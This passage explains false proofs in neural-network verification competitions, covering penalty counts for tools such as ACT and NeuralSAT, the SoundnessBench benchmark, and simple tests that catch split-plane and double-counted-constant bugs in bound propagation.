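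ACT also received penalties for 10 wrong answers or invalid counterexamples on other benchmarks. A false proof would probably go undetected on the transformer benchmark, because its designers had removed the images for which an attack found a counterexample. Until someone checks ACT's proofs, 123 is the safer figure for the state of the art.

### False proofs

The competition includes a benchmark, SoundnessBench, with hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks are unlikely to find. In 2026, NeuralSAT received eight penalties on it and α,β-CROWN received one. Across the regular track, NeuralSAT had 94 penalties and nnenum had 58. These counts include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs, so they overstate the number of false proofs. Agate's 955 penalties came largely from a bug in the code that writes out counterexamples.

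SoundnessBench uses only linear layers, convolutions and ReLUs, so a tool can pass it with faulty code for products.

Published results can also contain false proofs. Shi and colleagues noticed that the verifier Marabou had reportedly proved 96 of 100 images on a sigmoid network, although attacks had found counterexamples for 8 of the 100, which means at least four of those proofs must be wrong.

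A simple test catches many such errors. It runs the network on random inputs from a subproblem and checks that every intermediate value lies inside its interval and every product lies between its planes. ACT has a built-in check of this kind. The samples must satisfy the conditions of the split, since inputs that violate them can fail the test even when the code is correct.

Two mistakes should each have a separate test. The first is using the planes from one half of a split on the other half. On the half with x in [2, 3], the first lower plane is −x + 2y + 2. At the point (1, 2), which belongs to the other half, this plane equals 5, which is above the product, 2.

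The second mistake is to count a constant twice. A product passes coefficients back to both of its factors, but the plane's constant term must enter the final bound only once. LeCates and Wu avoid this in Luna by passing the constant only to the first input of each operation. Counting it twice would turn L1 on the running box into −x + y + 2, which is 0 at the corner (1, −1), where the product is −1.
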